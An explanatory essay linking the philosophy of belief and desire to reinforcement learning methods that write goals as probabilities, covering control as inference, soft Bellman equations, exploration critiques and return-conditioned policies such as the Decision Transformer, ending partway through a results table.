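# Goals written as beliefs: control as inference, active inference and return-conditioned policies

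## Belief, desire and the proposal to write goals as probabilities

In machine learning and neuroscience, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions: a chess program, a warehouse robot, a rat. Designers usually give an artificial agent a model of what is likely to happen and a separate measure of how good each outcome would be. Some frameworks instead express the goal as a probability, in the same terms as the model. In control as inference, the designer adds an event meaning "the agent succeeded", treats it as observed, and computes which actions are then probable. A return-conditioned policy learns to predict actions from the score that followed them, and the user then enters the score they want. Active inference, a theory of the brain that is also used to build artificial agents, puts the goal among the agent's expectations about what it will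 experience or, in later versions, in a separate probability distribution over the outcomes it prefers.

In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press consider a hungry rat that presses a lever. The everyday explanation is that the rat wants food and believes that pressing the lever brings it. On the alternative they examine, the rat presses because it expects itself to press, and it expects that because it expects not to be hungry. This last expectation is false, but the rat acts until it comes true instead of giving it up. Expectations normally change to fit the evidence. Someone who expects a train at nine and finds an empty platform changes her mind about the train. The rat's "expectation" may therefore not really be an expectation.

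### The Humean theory of motivation

Behind the everyday explanation stands a philosophical theory that takes its name from David Hume. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, state it as three claims:

1. Explaining an action that someone takes as a means to an end requires both a belief and a desire.
2. Desires do not reduce to beliefs.
3. Only desires have motivational force. A belief alone moves nobody.

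They credit the theory to a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson and to Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987).

The first paper in Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) concerns what it is to act for a reason. On Davidson's account, a person who does so has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. In Davidson's example, I flip the switch because I want to turn on the light and believe that flipping the switch will do it, though the belief is too obvious to mention. Pro attitudes include duties, tastes and passing fancies, and a person can have one without judging that the action is worth doing. A man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never think it a good idea, even as he gives in.

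Two further points in the paper bear on the rat. People who explain an action usually mention only the belief or only the desire. A sailor who says she is easing one sail because she thinks it will steady another need not add that she wants it steadied. An explanation that mentions only an expectation may therefore still depend on an unstated desire. Davidson also insists that the belief and the pro attitude must cause the action, because a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason.

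The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) credits Smith with a clear statement of the most widely held view of desire. On this view, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. If Nora desires tea, she will tend to do whatever she thinks will get her tea, such as putting the kettle on or asking a friend to. By this definition, the rat's expectation of food looks very much like a desire for food, since it disposes the rat to do whatever the rat predicts will lead to food.

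That argument for the Humean view is probably too quick. The same encyclopedia article includes a counterexample from Dennis Stampe. A tennis player believes that serving in a particular way will make her double fault, and her nerves then dispose her to serve that way, though she does not want to double fault. So a thought can bring about what it is about without being a desire for it. Some philosophers answer that a desire has the function of producing its object, whereas the nervous belief produces the fault by accident. This seems a reasonable repair, but it means that the causal pattern alone, a prediction followed by action that makes it true, is weaker evidence of desire than it first appears. Other theories tie desire to pleasure, or to seeing something as good, and on those theories a program might keep pursuing its target without desiring anything.

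### Direction of fit

Philosophers often explain the difference between belief and desire with a story from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose that both pieces of paper say "butter" but the basket contains margarine. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), the detective corrects the mistake by amending his list, while the shopper amends the contents of the basket. The shopper would not correct his mistake by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list.

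The detective's record resembles a belief because it should be corrected when it doesn't match the world. The shopping list resembles a desire because a mismatch should be fixed by changing the world instead. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, which is mind-to-world for beliefs and world-to-mind for desires.

Smith wanted something more exact than a metaphor, and proposed testing how a state of mind responds to a perception that contradicts its content. A belief that the road is dry tends to disappear when the person perceives that it isn't, whereas a desire that the road be dry tends to survive and to dispose the person to make it dry. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) gives counterexamples for both belief and desire. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on hot tarmac has no tendency to stop believing that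 the road is dry. A fair-weather fan really wants the 49ers to win, but stops wanting it once they start to lose. The obvious repair, requiring that the person believe the perception, makes the definition of belief circular. Sobel and Copp raise much the same difficulty for versions of the test based on what ought to change rather than what does.

This objection to defining belief and desire by direction of fit seems right. It is weaker against direction of fit as a description of how most beliefs and most desires behave, and Sobel and Copp themselves accept that the two are subject to different norms. With an artificial agent, an engineer can also avoid the circularity in practice by feeding in a contrary observation and checking which stored numbers change.

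Opponents of the Humean theory often say that a single state can have both directions of fit. Junker and colleagues point out that such an opponent can keep both directions and deny only that they belong to two different kinds of state. Smith thought a double state incoherent. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, objects that this confuses the contents of the state's two parts. Someone moved to act by her belief that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism. She is not trying to change whether racism is wrong. The belief-like part and the desire-like part are about different things, so one state can coherently have both. Holton thinks this leaves Smith with only an appeal to economy, that admitting such states adds no explanatory power.

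Neither point applies neatly to the rat. Its expectation has only one content, that it is not hungry, and this has to serve as both forecast and target, a combination Holton's reply avoids. And the predictive account attracts people because it is economical, using one kind of state in place of two.

### Rewards, policies and the two-option example

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical score. The score for a single step is the *reward*. The *return* is the total reward over an episode (one complete run of the task) or over the remainder of an episode. If three presses of the lever bring 1, 0 and 2 pellets, the return is 3 for the episode and 2 from the second press onwards. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, such as "Press with probability 0.9 when the light is on and 0.1 when it is off".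 If the light is on half the time, a rat following this policy presses on half of all occasions, since $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$.

One small decision problem is enough to compare the frameworks. The agent chooses once, between two options:

| Option | Possible rewards | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 for certain | 1 |
| Gamble | 3 with probability 0.25, otherwise 0 | 0.75 |

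Gamble's mean reward is $0.25 \times 3 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.75$, so an agent that maximises expected reward picks Safe, whose mean is 1. Mixing the two does not help. For example, choosing between them with a fair coin earns 0.875 on average. The example is set up so that the worse option has the highest possible payoff.

The numbers are rewards, not money, and they already express everything the designer cares about. A traveller who needs three coins for the last bus and has no use for one coin would be right to gamble, but for that traveller a single coin would not have a reward of 1. Control as inference, return-conditioned policies and both versions of active inference all start from the designer's rewards, so if one of them picks Gamble, the mistake comes from how it encodes the goal.

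The ordinary calculation keeps belief and desire separate, as the Humean theory does. The probability, 0.25, belongs with belief, and the payoff, 3, with desire. An agent that learns that Gamble pays off half the time will recompute its mean as 1.5 and switch, although its desires have not changed. Junker and colleagues report an argument that the empirical success of models that compute probabilities and values independently lends the Humean theory some support. It may lend a little, but how much depends on whether a model without the division could have predicted the same behaviour.

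### Probability as a measure of belief

Dewhurst's *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* gives the example of someone who picks up an umbrella. We take her to believe that it will rain and to desire not to get wet. In everyday talk, she either believes it will rain or she doesn't, but the frameworks here all use "belief" in the Bayesian sense, in which she assigns a probability to rain.

Suppose it rains on 20 mornings in 100. Her *prior*, the probability she gives to rain before she looks outside, is 0.2. Dark clouds appear on 90% of wet mornings and 30% of dry ones. These figures are the *likelihoods*, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Out of 100 mornings, 18 are wet with dark clouds and 24 are dry with dark clouds, so it rains on 18 of the 42 mornings with dark clouds. When she sees dark clouds, her new probability for rain, the *posterior*, is therefore $18/42$,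 or about 0.43. She gets from prior to posterior by *conditioning*, which means ruling out every possibility in which the evidence is absent and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The same 18 and 24 give the same 0.43 whether she has seen clouds or only supposes that there are some. One can therefore condition on events that have not happened, or on events that one would like to happen.

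Two more quantities measure whole distributions. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

Safe has only one outcome, so its entropy is 0. Gamble's is $-(0.25 \ln 0.25 + 0.75 \ln 0.75) \approx 0.56$. The maximum for two outcomes is about 0.69, the entropy of a fair coin.

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution, $P$, is from another, $Q$:

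$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i} .$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Suppose an optimist thinks Gamble pays 3 half the time, when it really does so a quarter of the time. With the true odds as $P$ and the optimist's as $Q$, the divergence is $0.25 \ln 0.5 + 0.75 \ln 1.5 \approx 0.13$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.14. Because the order matters, the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

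The order can determine whether the divergence is finite. Suppose an optimist is certain that Gamble pays 3. The divergence from the true odds to the optimist's is infinite, because the optimist gives zero probability to an outcome that happens three times in four. The divergence in the other direction is only $\ln 4$, about 1.39. Anyone who scores plans by KL divergence therefore has to choose an order and decide whether to give any outcome a probability of exactly zero.

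### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that a goal is "just a probability" might mean that an agent can *compute* with its goal as if it were a belief. The woman with the umbrella can suppose that she has arrived at work dry, work out what she probably did on the way, and do it, all without believing that she has arrived. A Humean can accept this claim because it is about a method of calculation.

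Or the speaker might mean that the agent *stores* its goal in the same form as its beliefs, so that a program has one table of probabilities for what will happen and another for what it is to bring about. This is a stronger claim, because it concerns how the agent is built as well as what it calculates. Still, Anscombe's two pieces of paper already had the same form. Both had "butter" written on them, and a stranger who found them might not have been able to tell which was which. They differed in what each man did when the basket held margarine.

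The remaining possibility is that the goal *is* a belief, which is the view of those who say that predictive theories of the brain dispense with desire. This is the only one of the three claims that contradicts the Humean theory. Dewhurst separates two senses of "belief", and the claim means something different in each. If any probability an agent carries counts as a belief, then a goal written as a probability is a belief by definition, and the claim is only about how the word is used. The claim is more substantive if "belief" keeps more of its everyday meaning, but a belief in that sense ought to change when the world turns out otherwise, and the rat's expectation does not.

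Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another. A proof that a planning problem has the same solution as an inference problem supports the claim about computing, but it does not show how any agent stores its goal, let alone that the agent believes it will succeed. Still, it would be hasty to conclude that only the notation has changed. If a designer replaces an agent's reward with a prior, an observed success or a target return, and the agent keeps pursuing the same things, it remains an open question whether the designer has removed a desire or renamed it.

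## Control as inference: treating success as something observed

Control as inference grew partly out of a wish to reuse software. In the 1980s researchers had general algorithms for calculating probabilities in a *belief network*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. They represented decision problems with an *influence diagram*, which adds the available choices and the value of each outcome, and solved them with separate algorithms. *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (Cooper, 1988) showed how to turn an influence diagram into a belief network, so that researchers could also use any algorithm for calculating probabilities to make decisions.

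Cooper replaces each choice with an ordinary random variable and the value with a yes-or-no variable. The probability of "yes" rises in a straight line from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, so the action most likely to lead to "yes" also has the highest expected value. In Cooper's example, values run from −3 to 7, so a value of 4 becomes a probability of 0.7. In the two-option example, rewards run from 0 to 3, so a reward of 1 becomes a probability of 1/3. Safe leads to "yes" with probability 1/3 and Gamble with probability 1/4, so the method correctly picks Safe.

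In *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, Shachter and Peot (1992) instead enter "yes" as if someone had observed it and ask which action the agent probably took. If Safe and Gamble start out equally probable, Bayes's rule gives Safe a probability of $\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/4} = 4/7$, about 0.57. Shachter and Peot concede that it may seem surprising to choose the most probable action given the best possible outcome, but this maximises expected utility when all actions have the same prior. The probability of an action given success is then proportional to the probability of success given the action, which is a rescaled expected utility under Cooper's scaling.

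### From single decisions to long plans

Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, applied the idea to sequences of actions, computing which actions are probable given that the agent reaches a goal within a set number of steps. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out two weaknesses in this method. It requires the number of steps to be fixed in advance, and the most probable sequence of actions does not necessarily have the highest expected return.

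Toussaint and Storkey's own version treats the length of the episode, $T$, as unknown, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^T$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. Long episodes are less probable than short ones, which has the same effect as discounting, where a reward $t$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its size. The probability of observing a reward then equals $1-\gamma$ times the expected discounted return, so the policy that makes the observation most probable is also the best policy. They tested this on a maze of 100 by 100 squares in which a fifth of moves went astray. Their policies matched those of standard planning methods wherever the agent was at all likely to go. This is to be expected, because with exact inference their algorithm is effectively policy iteration, a standard planning method. It becomes a different algorithm only with approximate inference, which they used for problems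 with continuous states.

Other researchers came to similar mathematics from control engineering. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) traces the connection to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating the past states of a system could also solve certain control problems. Emanuel Todorov described a class of decision problems that become unusually easy to solve in this form, Hilbert Kappen developed a continuous-time version, and Brian Ziebart used the framework to infer people's rewards from their behaviour. Levine's tutorial, now the standard reference, combined these approaches in one model.

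### The optimality variable

In Levine's model, an agent at step $t$ is in a situation, or *state*, $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The *dynamics*, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, give the probability of each next state. A complete sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, written $\tau$, and nothing defined so far distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones.

Levine therefore adds an *optimality variable* $O_t$ at each step, which equals 1 if the step went well and 0 if it did not. Its probability depends on the reward:

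$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t)) .$$

A probability cannot exceed 1, so this definition requires rewards of zero or less. If the highest reward is 3, the designer subtracts 3 from every reward. A step with the highest reward is then certain to count as a success, and a step worth one unit less succeeds with probability $e^{-1}$, about 0.37. When all episodes have the same length, the subtraction scales every trajectory's probability of success by the same factor, so it doesn't change any decisions.

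This scale is exponential, unlike Cooper's linear one. An exponential suits long tasks because it turns the sum of rewards over an episode into a product, $\exp(r_1 + r_2) = \exp(r_1) \times \exp(r_2)$, and the probabilities of separate successes multiply. The probability that every step goes well therefore depends only on the return.

The agent now conditions on $O_t = 1$ at every step. If all actions are equally probable beforehand, Bayes's rule gives

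$$p(\tau \mid O_{1:T} = 1) \propto \left[ p(s_1) \prod_{t} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \right] \exp\left( \sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t) \right) .$$

The part in square brackets measures how probable the trajectory's events are under the dynamics, and the last factor measures how probable its success is. If the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that each action has only one possible result, the part in brackets is the same for every possible trajectory from a given starting state. The trajectory with the highest return is then the most probable, and others become exponentially less probable as their returns fall.

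### Working backwards

Listing every trajectory is hopeless in a task of any size. Levine's algorithm instead starts at the last step and works backwards, computing two probabilities for each step: that everything from here on goes well given the state, and that it goes well given the state and the action. It is easier to see what is going on if we take logarithms. Call the logarithm of the probability given the state $V(s)$, and the logarithm of the probability given both state and action $Q(s,a)$. With deterministic dynamics, where action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, they satisfy

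$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a) .$$

The sum omits a constant that comes from the actions' equal prior probabilities and doesn't affect the choice. The agent takes action $a$ with probability $\exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$.

These are the *soft Bellman equations*. In the ordinary Bellman equation, the value of a state is the largest $Q$ of any action there. The soft version uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is close to the largest $Q$ when one action is much better than the rest, but higher when several are about equally good. Two actions with $Q = 0$ give $V = \log 2$, about 0.69, while actions with $Q = 0$ and $Q = -10$ give a $V$ of almost exactly 0.

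If we undo the logarithm, $\exp V(s)$ is a weighted sum of $\exp V$ at the next states, so equations that each contained a maximum become linear. This also makes Todorov's problems easy to solve. *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* tests his method in robot navigation.

When results depend on chance, conditioning on success also makes lucky results look more probable than they are. Levine's correction holds the dynamics fixed and lets only the actions change, so $Q$ includes the average of $V$ over the possible next states.

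### Reward plus entropy

The resulting agent does not quite maximise reward. Write $p^*(a) = \exp(Q(a) - V)$ for the policy that the inference produces in some state. For any other policy $\pi$ in that state, a little rearranging gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(a) + H(\pi) = V - D(\pi \,\|\, p^*) ,$$

where $H$ is entropy and $D$ is KL divergence. Any divergence from $p^*$ lowers the total, so $p^*$ is the policy that maximises expected value plus entropy, and the maximum is the soft value $V$. Levine derives the same result for whole trajectories: under deterministic dynamics, conditioning on success gives the policy that maximises the expected return plus the entropy of the agent's choices along the way. Researchers call this objective *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*.

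Replacing Gamble with Steady, which pays 0.75 for certain, removes the luck from the two-option example and shows what the entropy does. Subtracting 1 from both rewards gives 0 for Safe and −0.25 for Steady. Safe therefore succeeds with probability 1 and Steady with probability $e^{-0.25}$, about 0.78. Conditioning on success gives Safe a probability of $1/1.78$, or 0.56.

That is a weak preference for an option that is better every time. On the original rewards, the agent earns 0.89 on average and its choice has an entropy of 0.69, for a total score of 1.58. Always choosing Safe earns 1 but has no entropy, so it scores 1. Choosing by a fair coin flip scores 1.57.

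With more than one step, the entropy term can reverse a preference. Suppose an agent must go through door A or door B, and each leads to a room with three buttons. In room A one button gives a reward of 0 and the other two give −10 each, while in room B every button gives −1. An ordinary planner goes through door A and presses the button with reward 0. The soft value of room A is almost exactly 0, but the soft value of room B is $\log(3e^{-1})$, about 0.10, so the agent goes through door B 52% of the time. The ordinary planner's choice is still the most probable single plan, at 48%, but the three plans in room B have 17% each and are more probable together. Inference adds up probabilities over plans, so a door is more likely to be chosen if it leads to many fairly good plans.

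Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A robot with many acceptable ways to complete a task may cope better when one stops working. But if the reward already includes everything that matters to the designer, as the two-option example assumes, then the designer did not ask for variety.

### Temperature

Designers control the effect by dividing the reward by a *temperature*, $\alpha$, so that $p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t,a_t)/\alpha)$. The agent then maximises expected return plus $\alpha$ times the entropy. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, a small shortfall in reward becomes strong evidence against an action, and the solution approaches ordinary reward maximisation.

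| Temperature | Probability of Safe over Steady | Probability of door A over door B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.9999 |

Levine notes that the temperature adds no generality, because dividing it by ten has the same effect as multiplying every reward by ten. An ordinary reward maximiser would make the same choices after that multiplication, but here the probability of Safe rises from 0.56 to 0.92. A designer who writes a goal this way therefore has to decide how strong each preference is, as well as which outcomes are better and by what proportion.

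### What the method bought in practice

Most of the practical influence has come through two algorithms from 2018. *Soft actor-critic*, by Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues, trains one neural network to estimate $Q$ and another to choose actions with probabilities close to those the soft equations prescribe. It stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, even though earlier policies produced most of it. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as the main benefit of the inference view, since other methods that reuse old data need correction factors that can make learning erratic. The entropy bonus also keeps the agent trying different actions. In practice, soft actor-critic trains two estimates of $Q$ and uses the lower one, because a single estimate tends to be too high.

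*Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation* (MPO), by Abbas Abdolmaleki and colleagues, conditions on success repeatedly. Each round multiplies the current policy's probability for each action by $\exp(Q/\eta)$, where $\eta$ is a temperature, and trains the network to imitate the result, which becomes the starting point for the next round. For Safe and Steady with $\eta = 1$, an idealised version of this update moves the probability of Safe from 0.5 to 0.56 after one round, 0.92 after ten and 0.99 after twenty. Because each round conditions on success again, as if it were new evidence, the preference for variety fades even though the temperature stays fixed. The actual algorithm also adjusts $\eta$ and limits how far the policy may move in a round.

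The framework also applies to planning. Piche and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Planning with Sequential Monte Carlo Methods*, treat planning as inference about the best future trajectories and approximate the answer by sampling, so their method works in continuous spaces with a fixed amount of computation. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Control as Hybrid Inference*, use soft actor-critic to propose an initial sequence of actions, which a planner then refines. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the combination did better than either soft actor-critic or a planner alone, though the planner did worse than in earlier published work, probably because it had fewer parameters.

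The approach is still in use. *FLAG* (2026) trains *flow policies*, networks that turn random noise into an action in gradual steps. It starts from the same optimality variables and alternates between the same two stages as MPO. *Reinforcement Learning* also lists some methods that language models use to search for better answers as they run.

### What the agent does not know

Levine lists "a natural exploration strategy" among the framework's attractions. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, argue that this strategy can fail badly because it leaves out the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Trying something unfamiliar may be worthwhile for what the agent learns, even if the expected reward is poor.

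They use a simple problem to show this. An agent chooses repeatedly among $N$ actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 is equally likely to give 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent doesn't know which. All the other actions give slightly less than 1. Over a long run, the agent should try action 2 once and then settle on whichever action is best. If action 2 gives −2, the trial loses 3 compared with action 1. If it gives 2, the trial loses nothing, so the average loss, or *regret*, is 1.5.

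*Soft Q-learning*, an algorithm that applies the soft Bellman equations to the agent's current estimates, does much worse. Action 2 has an expected reward of 0, so the algorithm ranks it below every alternative. With 100 actions and a temperature of 1, the agent tries action 2 about once in 270 attempts. Lowering the temperature to 0.2, which would help with the doors, reduces this to about once in 14,600. O'Donoghue and colleagues find that regret grows at best linearly with the number of actions, and typically exponentially.

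The name "optimality variable" makes the problem easy to miss. Action 2 has an even chance of being the best action, but at a temperature of 1 the algorithm gives it a "probability" of about 0.004. That number is a rescaled reward estimate and bears little relation to how likely the action is to be optimal.

*Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933, does use the real probability. Before each episode, the agent randomly draws one possible environment according to its probability given the evidence, then acts as if it were the true one. Its average regret on this problem is 2. O'Donoghue and colleagues prefer a smaller change to the inference framework, called *K-learning*. Soft Q-learning averages an action's reward over the possible environments and then takes the exponential. K-learning takes the exponential in each environment before averaging, so a chance of a large reward counts for more.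 In the example above, with a temperature of 0.2, this raises the probability of trying action 2 from one in 14,600 to 43%. Regret stays at or below about 2.2 however many actions there are.

This optimism is reasonable here because the agent can find out whether it was right. One trial of action 2 removes the uncertainty about its reward, whereas a hundred trials of Gamble would not make its next result any less random. In practice, K-learning approximates the calculation with a bonus for unfamiliar actions, which shrinks as the agent tries them.

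The algorithms were also tested on DeepSea, a grid of $N$ rows and columns in which the agent drops one row at each step and moves left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must go right every time to reach it. An agent that moves at random succeeds about once in $2^N$ episodes, which for 20 rows is about once in a million. K-learning and Thompson sampling solved large grids and soft Q-learning did not, both with tables and with small neural networks.

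The criticism seems correct, but it applies to fewer tasks than it may first appear. Many tasks give frequent rewards that guide the agent, and O'Donoghue and colleagues themselves say that algorithms from this family can do extremely well when exploration is not the main difficulty. The gap remains, though, and *Reinforcement Learning* notes in a footnote that its account of the framework does not cover exploration, which needs additional methods.

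*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) addresses the distortion caused by entropy. It drops the optimality variables and gives each whole policy a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return. The agent draws one policy and sticks to it. In the two-option example, which involves luck, Safe gets a probability of $e^{1}/(e^{1} + e^{0.75})$, or 0.56, the same as when it is compared with Steady.

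Tolpin uses another small problem to distinguish this scheme from maximum-entropy learning. One action ends the episode with a reward of 1. The other gives no reward and either returns the agent to the same choice, with probability $\rho$, or ends the episode. Under Tolpin's scheme, the agent takes the reward with probability 0.73 whatever $\rho$ is. If $\rho$ is 0.9, solving the soft Bellman equation shows that a maximum-entropy agent takes the reward only 22% of the time on each visit, because every return to the choice brings another entropy bonus. Although it often delays, it still gets the reward in about 74% of episodes.

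Tolpin's scheme does not help with the two doors. Each of the 18 deterministic policies specifies a door and a button for each room. Half of them go through door B, and together these again have a probability of 52%. The best policies are individually the most probable, as Tolpin intends, but an agent that samples a policy according to these probabilities will often get one of the many mediocre ones.

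### Reward as a likelihood

Tschantz and colleagues write the agent's whole model as a product:

$$p(\tau, O_{1:T}) = p(s_1) \prod_t p(O_t \mid s_t, a_t)\; p_\lambda(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; p(a_t) .$$

The agent can learn the parameters of the dynamics, $\lambda$, from experience. The optimality term, $\exp(r)$, comes from the reward. In Bayesian terms, the reward enters as a likelihood, with $O = 1$ as the evidence. The designer specifies the reward separately from the model of the world.

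This likelihood is hard to call a belief about anything. If a designer lowers every reward by 5, each step's probability of success falls to about a 150th of what it was, yet in episodes of fixed length the agent acts exactly as before. No observation could show which of the two probabilities was right. Levine also points out that deleting the optimality variables and multiplying each trajectory's probability by $\exp(r)$ directly gives the same results.

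The separation is less strict for actions than for the world's dynamics, which the agent can check against what happens next. Levine notes that the reward can absorb any prior over actions. At a temperature of 1, making Safe twice as probable as Steady in the prior has the same effect as adding $\log 2$, about 0.69, to Safe's reward, so an observer could not tell from behaviour alone whether the agent had a habit or a preference.

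The agent also doesn't have to expect success. In the problem with two doors, an agent that picks its door and button at random has only a 35% chance of success according to the model, but it still conditions on success. It supposes that it has succeeded and reasons from there, as the woman with the umbrella supposes that she has arrived at work dry. If the plan then fails, the agent may revise $\lambda$ and choose differently next time, but it will still set $O$ to 1.

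## Return-conditioned policies: upside-down reinforcement learning and decision transformers

A return-conditioned policy takes a return as an input and predicts the action. The user can change that return from one episode to the next, whereas control as inference always conditions on the same event, that the agent succeeded. Most reinforcement learning methods instead learn to predict the return that will follow an action, as $Q$ does in the soft Bellman equations, and then pick an action with a high predicted return.

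Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed this reversal, and Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built a working algorithm from it. If Safe returns 1 and Steady returns 0.75, an ordinary agent learns both returns and compares them. An upside-down agent learns that a return of 1 came from Safe and a return of 0.75 from Steady. If the user enters 1, it picks Safe every time, while control as inference at a temperature of 1 picks Safe only 56% of the time. If the user enters 0.75, it picks Steady, because it tries to match the number rather than beat it. Schmidhuber also describes a switch that changes the command to "more than this much". The agent learns to follow that command from past experience in which the return exceeded the number.

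### Commands and relabelled episodes

In Srivastava and colleagues' algorithm, a command has two parts: a desired return $g$ and a horizon $h$, the number of steps in which to get it. Their *behaviour function* gives the probability of each action under a command:

$$B(a \mid s, g, h) = P(\text{the agent took } a \mid \text{it was in } s \text{ and the next } h \text{ steps brought } g) .$$

In a small enough problem, one can estimate this by taking every stretch of past experience that began in state $s$, lasted $h$ steps and brought a total reward of $g$, and calculating the fraction that began with action $a$. In their toy example, the first action gives a reward of 2 and the second gives 1. After the first action, the agent can take another step with a reward of $-1$. The command "2 in one step" therefore calls for the first action, and "1 in one step" calls for the second. But "1 in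 two steps" calls for the first action, because the two rewards add up to $2 - 1 = 1$.

Most commands have no exact match in past experience, so Srivastava and colleagues train a neural network to approximate these fractions. They create training examples by relabelling past episodes. If an agent aimed for 200 points and got 40, its actions are still an example of how to get 40. The algorithm therefore changes the command to 40 and trains the network to predict the action that the agent actually took. Schmidhuber points out that any two moments in an episode give a training example, so 1,000 steps yield about half a million. Srivastava and colleagues used only stretches that ran to the end of an episode.

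The algorithm favours high returns only because of two further rules. It stores only the best episodes found so far, and it bases new commands on the best of those. The new horizon is the average length of these episodes, and the new desired return is a random number between their mean return and one standard deviation above it. If their returns were 90, 100 and 110, the new desired return would be between 100 and about 108. Successful attempts then join the stored episodes and raise the desired returns in later commands.

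After each step of an episode, the program subtracts the reward from the desired return and shortens the horizon by one step. If the command is 100 points in 50 steps and the agent collects 30 points in the first 10, the command becomes 70 points in 40 steps.

Srivastava and colleagues tested upside-down reinforcement learning on four simulated tasks, with 20 runs of each. The agent learned to land a spacecraft about as well as a standard Q-learning method, though another established algorithm did better. It clearly beat both on a game based on *Doom*. On a swimming robot it beat two of three other algorithms and matched the third, but it learned to balance a double pendulum much more slowly than the others, and in some runs it never did. When they withheld all reward until the last step of each episode, the established algorithms became unstable, slowed down or failed, while the upside-down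 agent kept much of its performance. This is expected, because relabelling uses only the total reward for a stretch of experience, regardless of when the rewards arrived.

When Srivastava and colleagues simply listed the command alongside the other inputs, training was very unreliable. They had to use layers in which the command multiplies other signals, which makes the command hard for the network to ignore. This difficulty matters for the question of what such an agent wants.

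### The Decision Transformer

Two years later, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the same idea to *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent has to learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot try anything out. They used a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence. Each step of an episode contributes three items:

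$$\dots,\ \hat R_t,\ s_t,\ a_t,\ \hat R_{t+1},\ s_{t+1},\ a_{t+1},\ \dots \qquad \text{where} \quad \hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T .$$

The *return-to-go*, $\hat R_t$, is the return over the rest of the episode. The network sees the last $K$ steps and learns to predict the recorded actions. For a choice among separate actions, such as the buttons of a game controller, the training loss is

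$$L = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid \hat R_{\le t}, s_{\le t}, a_{<t}) ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and the sum runs over those $K$ steps. For continuous movements, the loss is the squared difference between predicted and recorded actions. At run time the user enters a target return, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, compares the episode to a sentence and the desired return to a prompt.

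Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with random walks on a network of points, where each step gives a reward of −1 until the walker reaches the goal. From each point, some walks reach the goal quickly by chance. A model trained only on the random walks can find shortest paths if it conditions on the highest return available from each point.

They mainly compared the Decision Transformer with *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), a standard offline method designed to keep its estimates low for actions missing from the data. On four Atari games, trained on 1% of an earlier agent's experience, the Decision Transformer did better on Breakout (268 to 211, where 100 is a professional player's score) and Seaquest, slightly worse on Pong, and far worse on Qbert (15 to 104). On D4RL, a collection of data from simulated robots, it averaged 74.7 over nine walking and running datasets, against 63.9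 for CQL, where an expert scores 100. In a third task, the agent had to pick up a key in one room to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. After training on 10,000 random episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%.

These results attracted a lot of attention, but the D4RL lead was smaller than it looked. Chen and colleagues had taken CQL's scores from its original paper, which used an earlier version of the datasets. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, reran CQL on the corrected version. Averaging the scores they report for the same nine datasets gives:

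| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| CQL, rerun | 80.6 |
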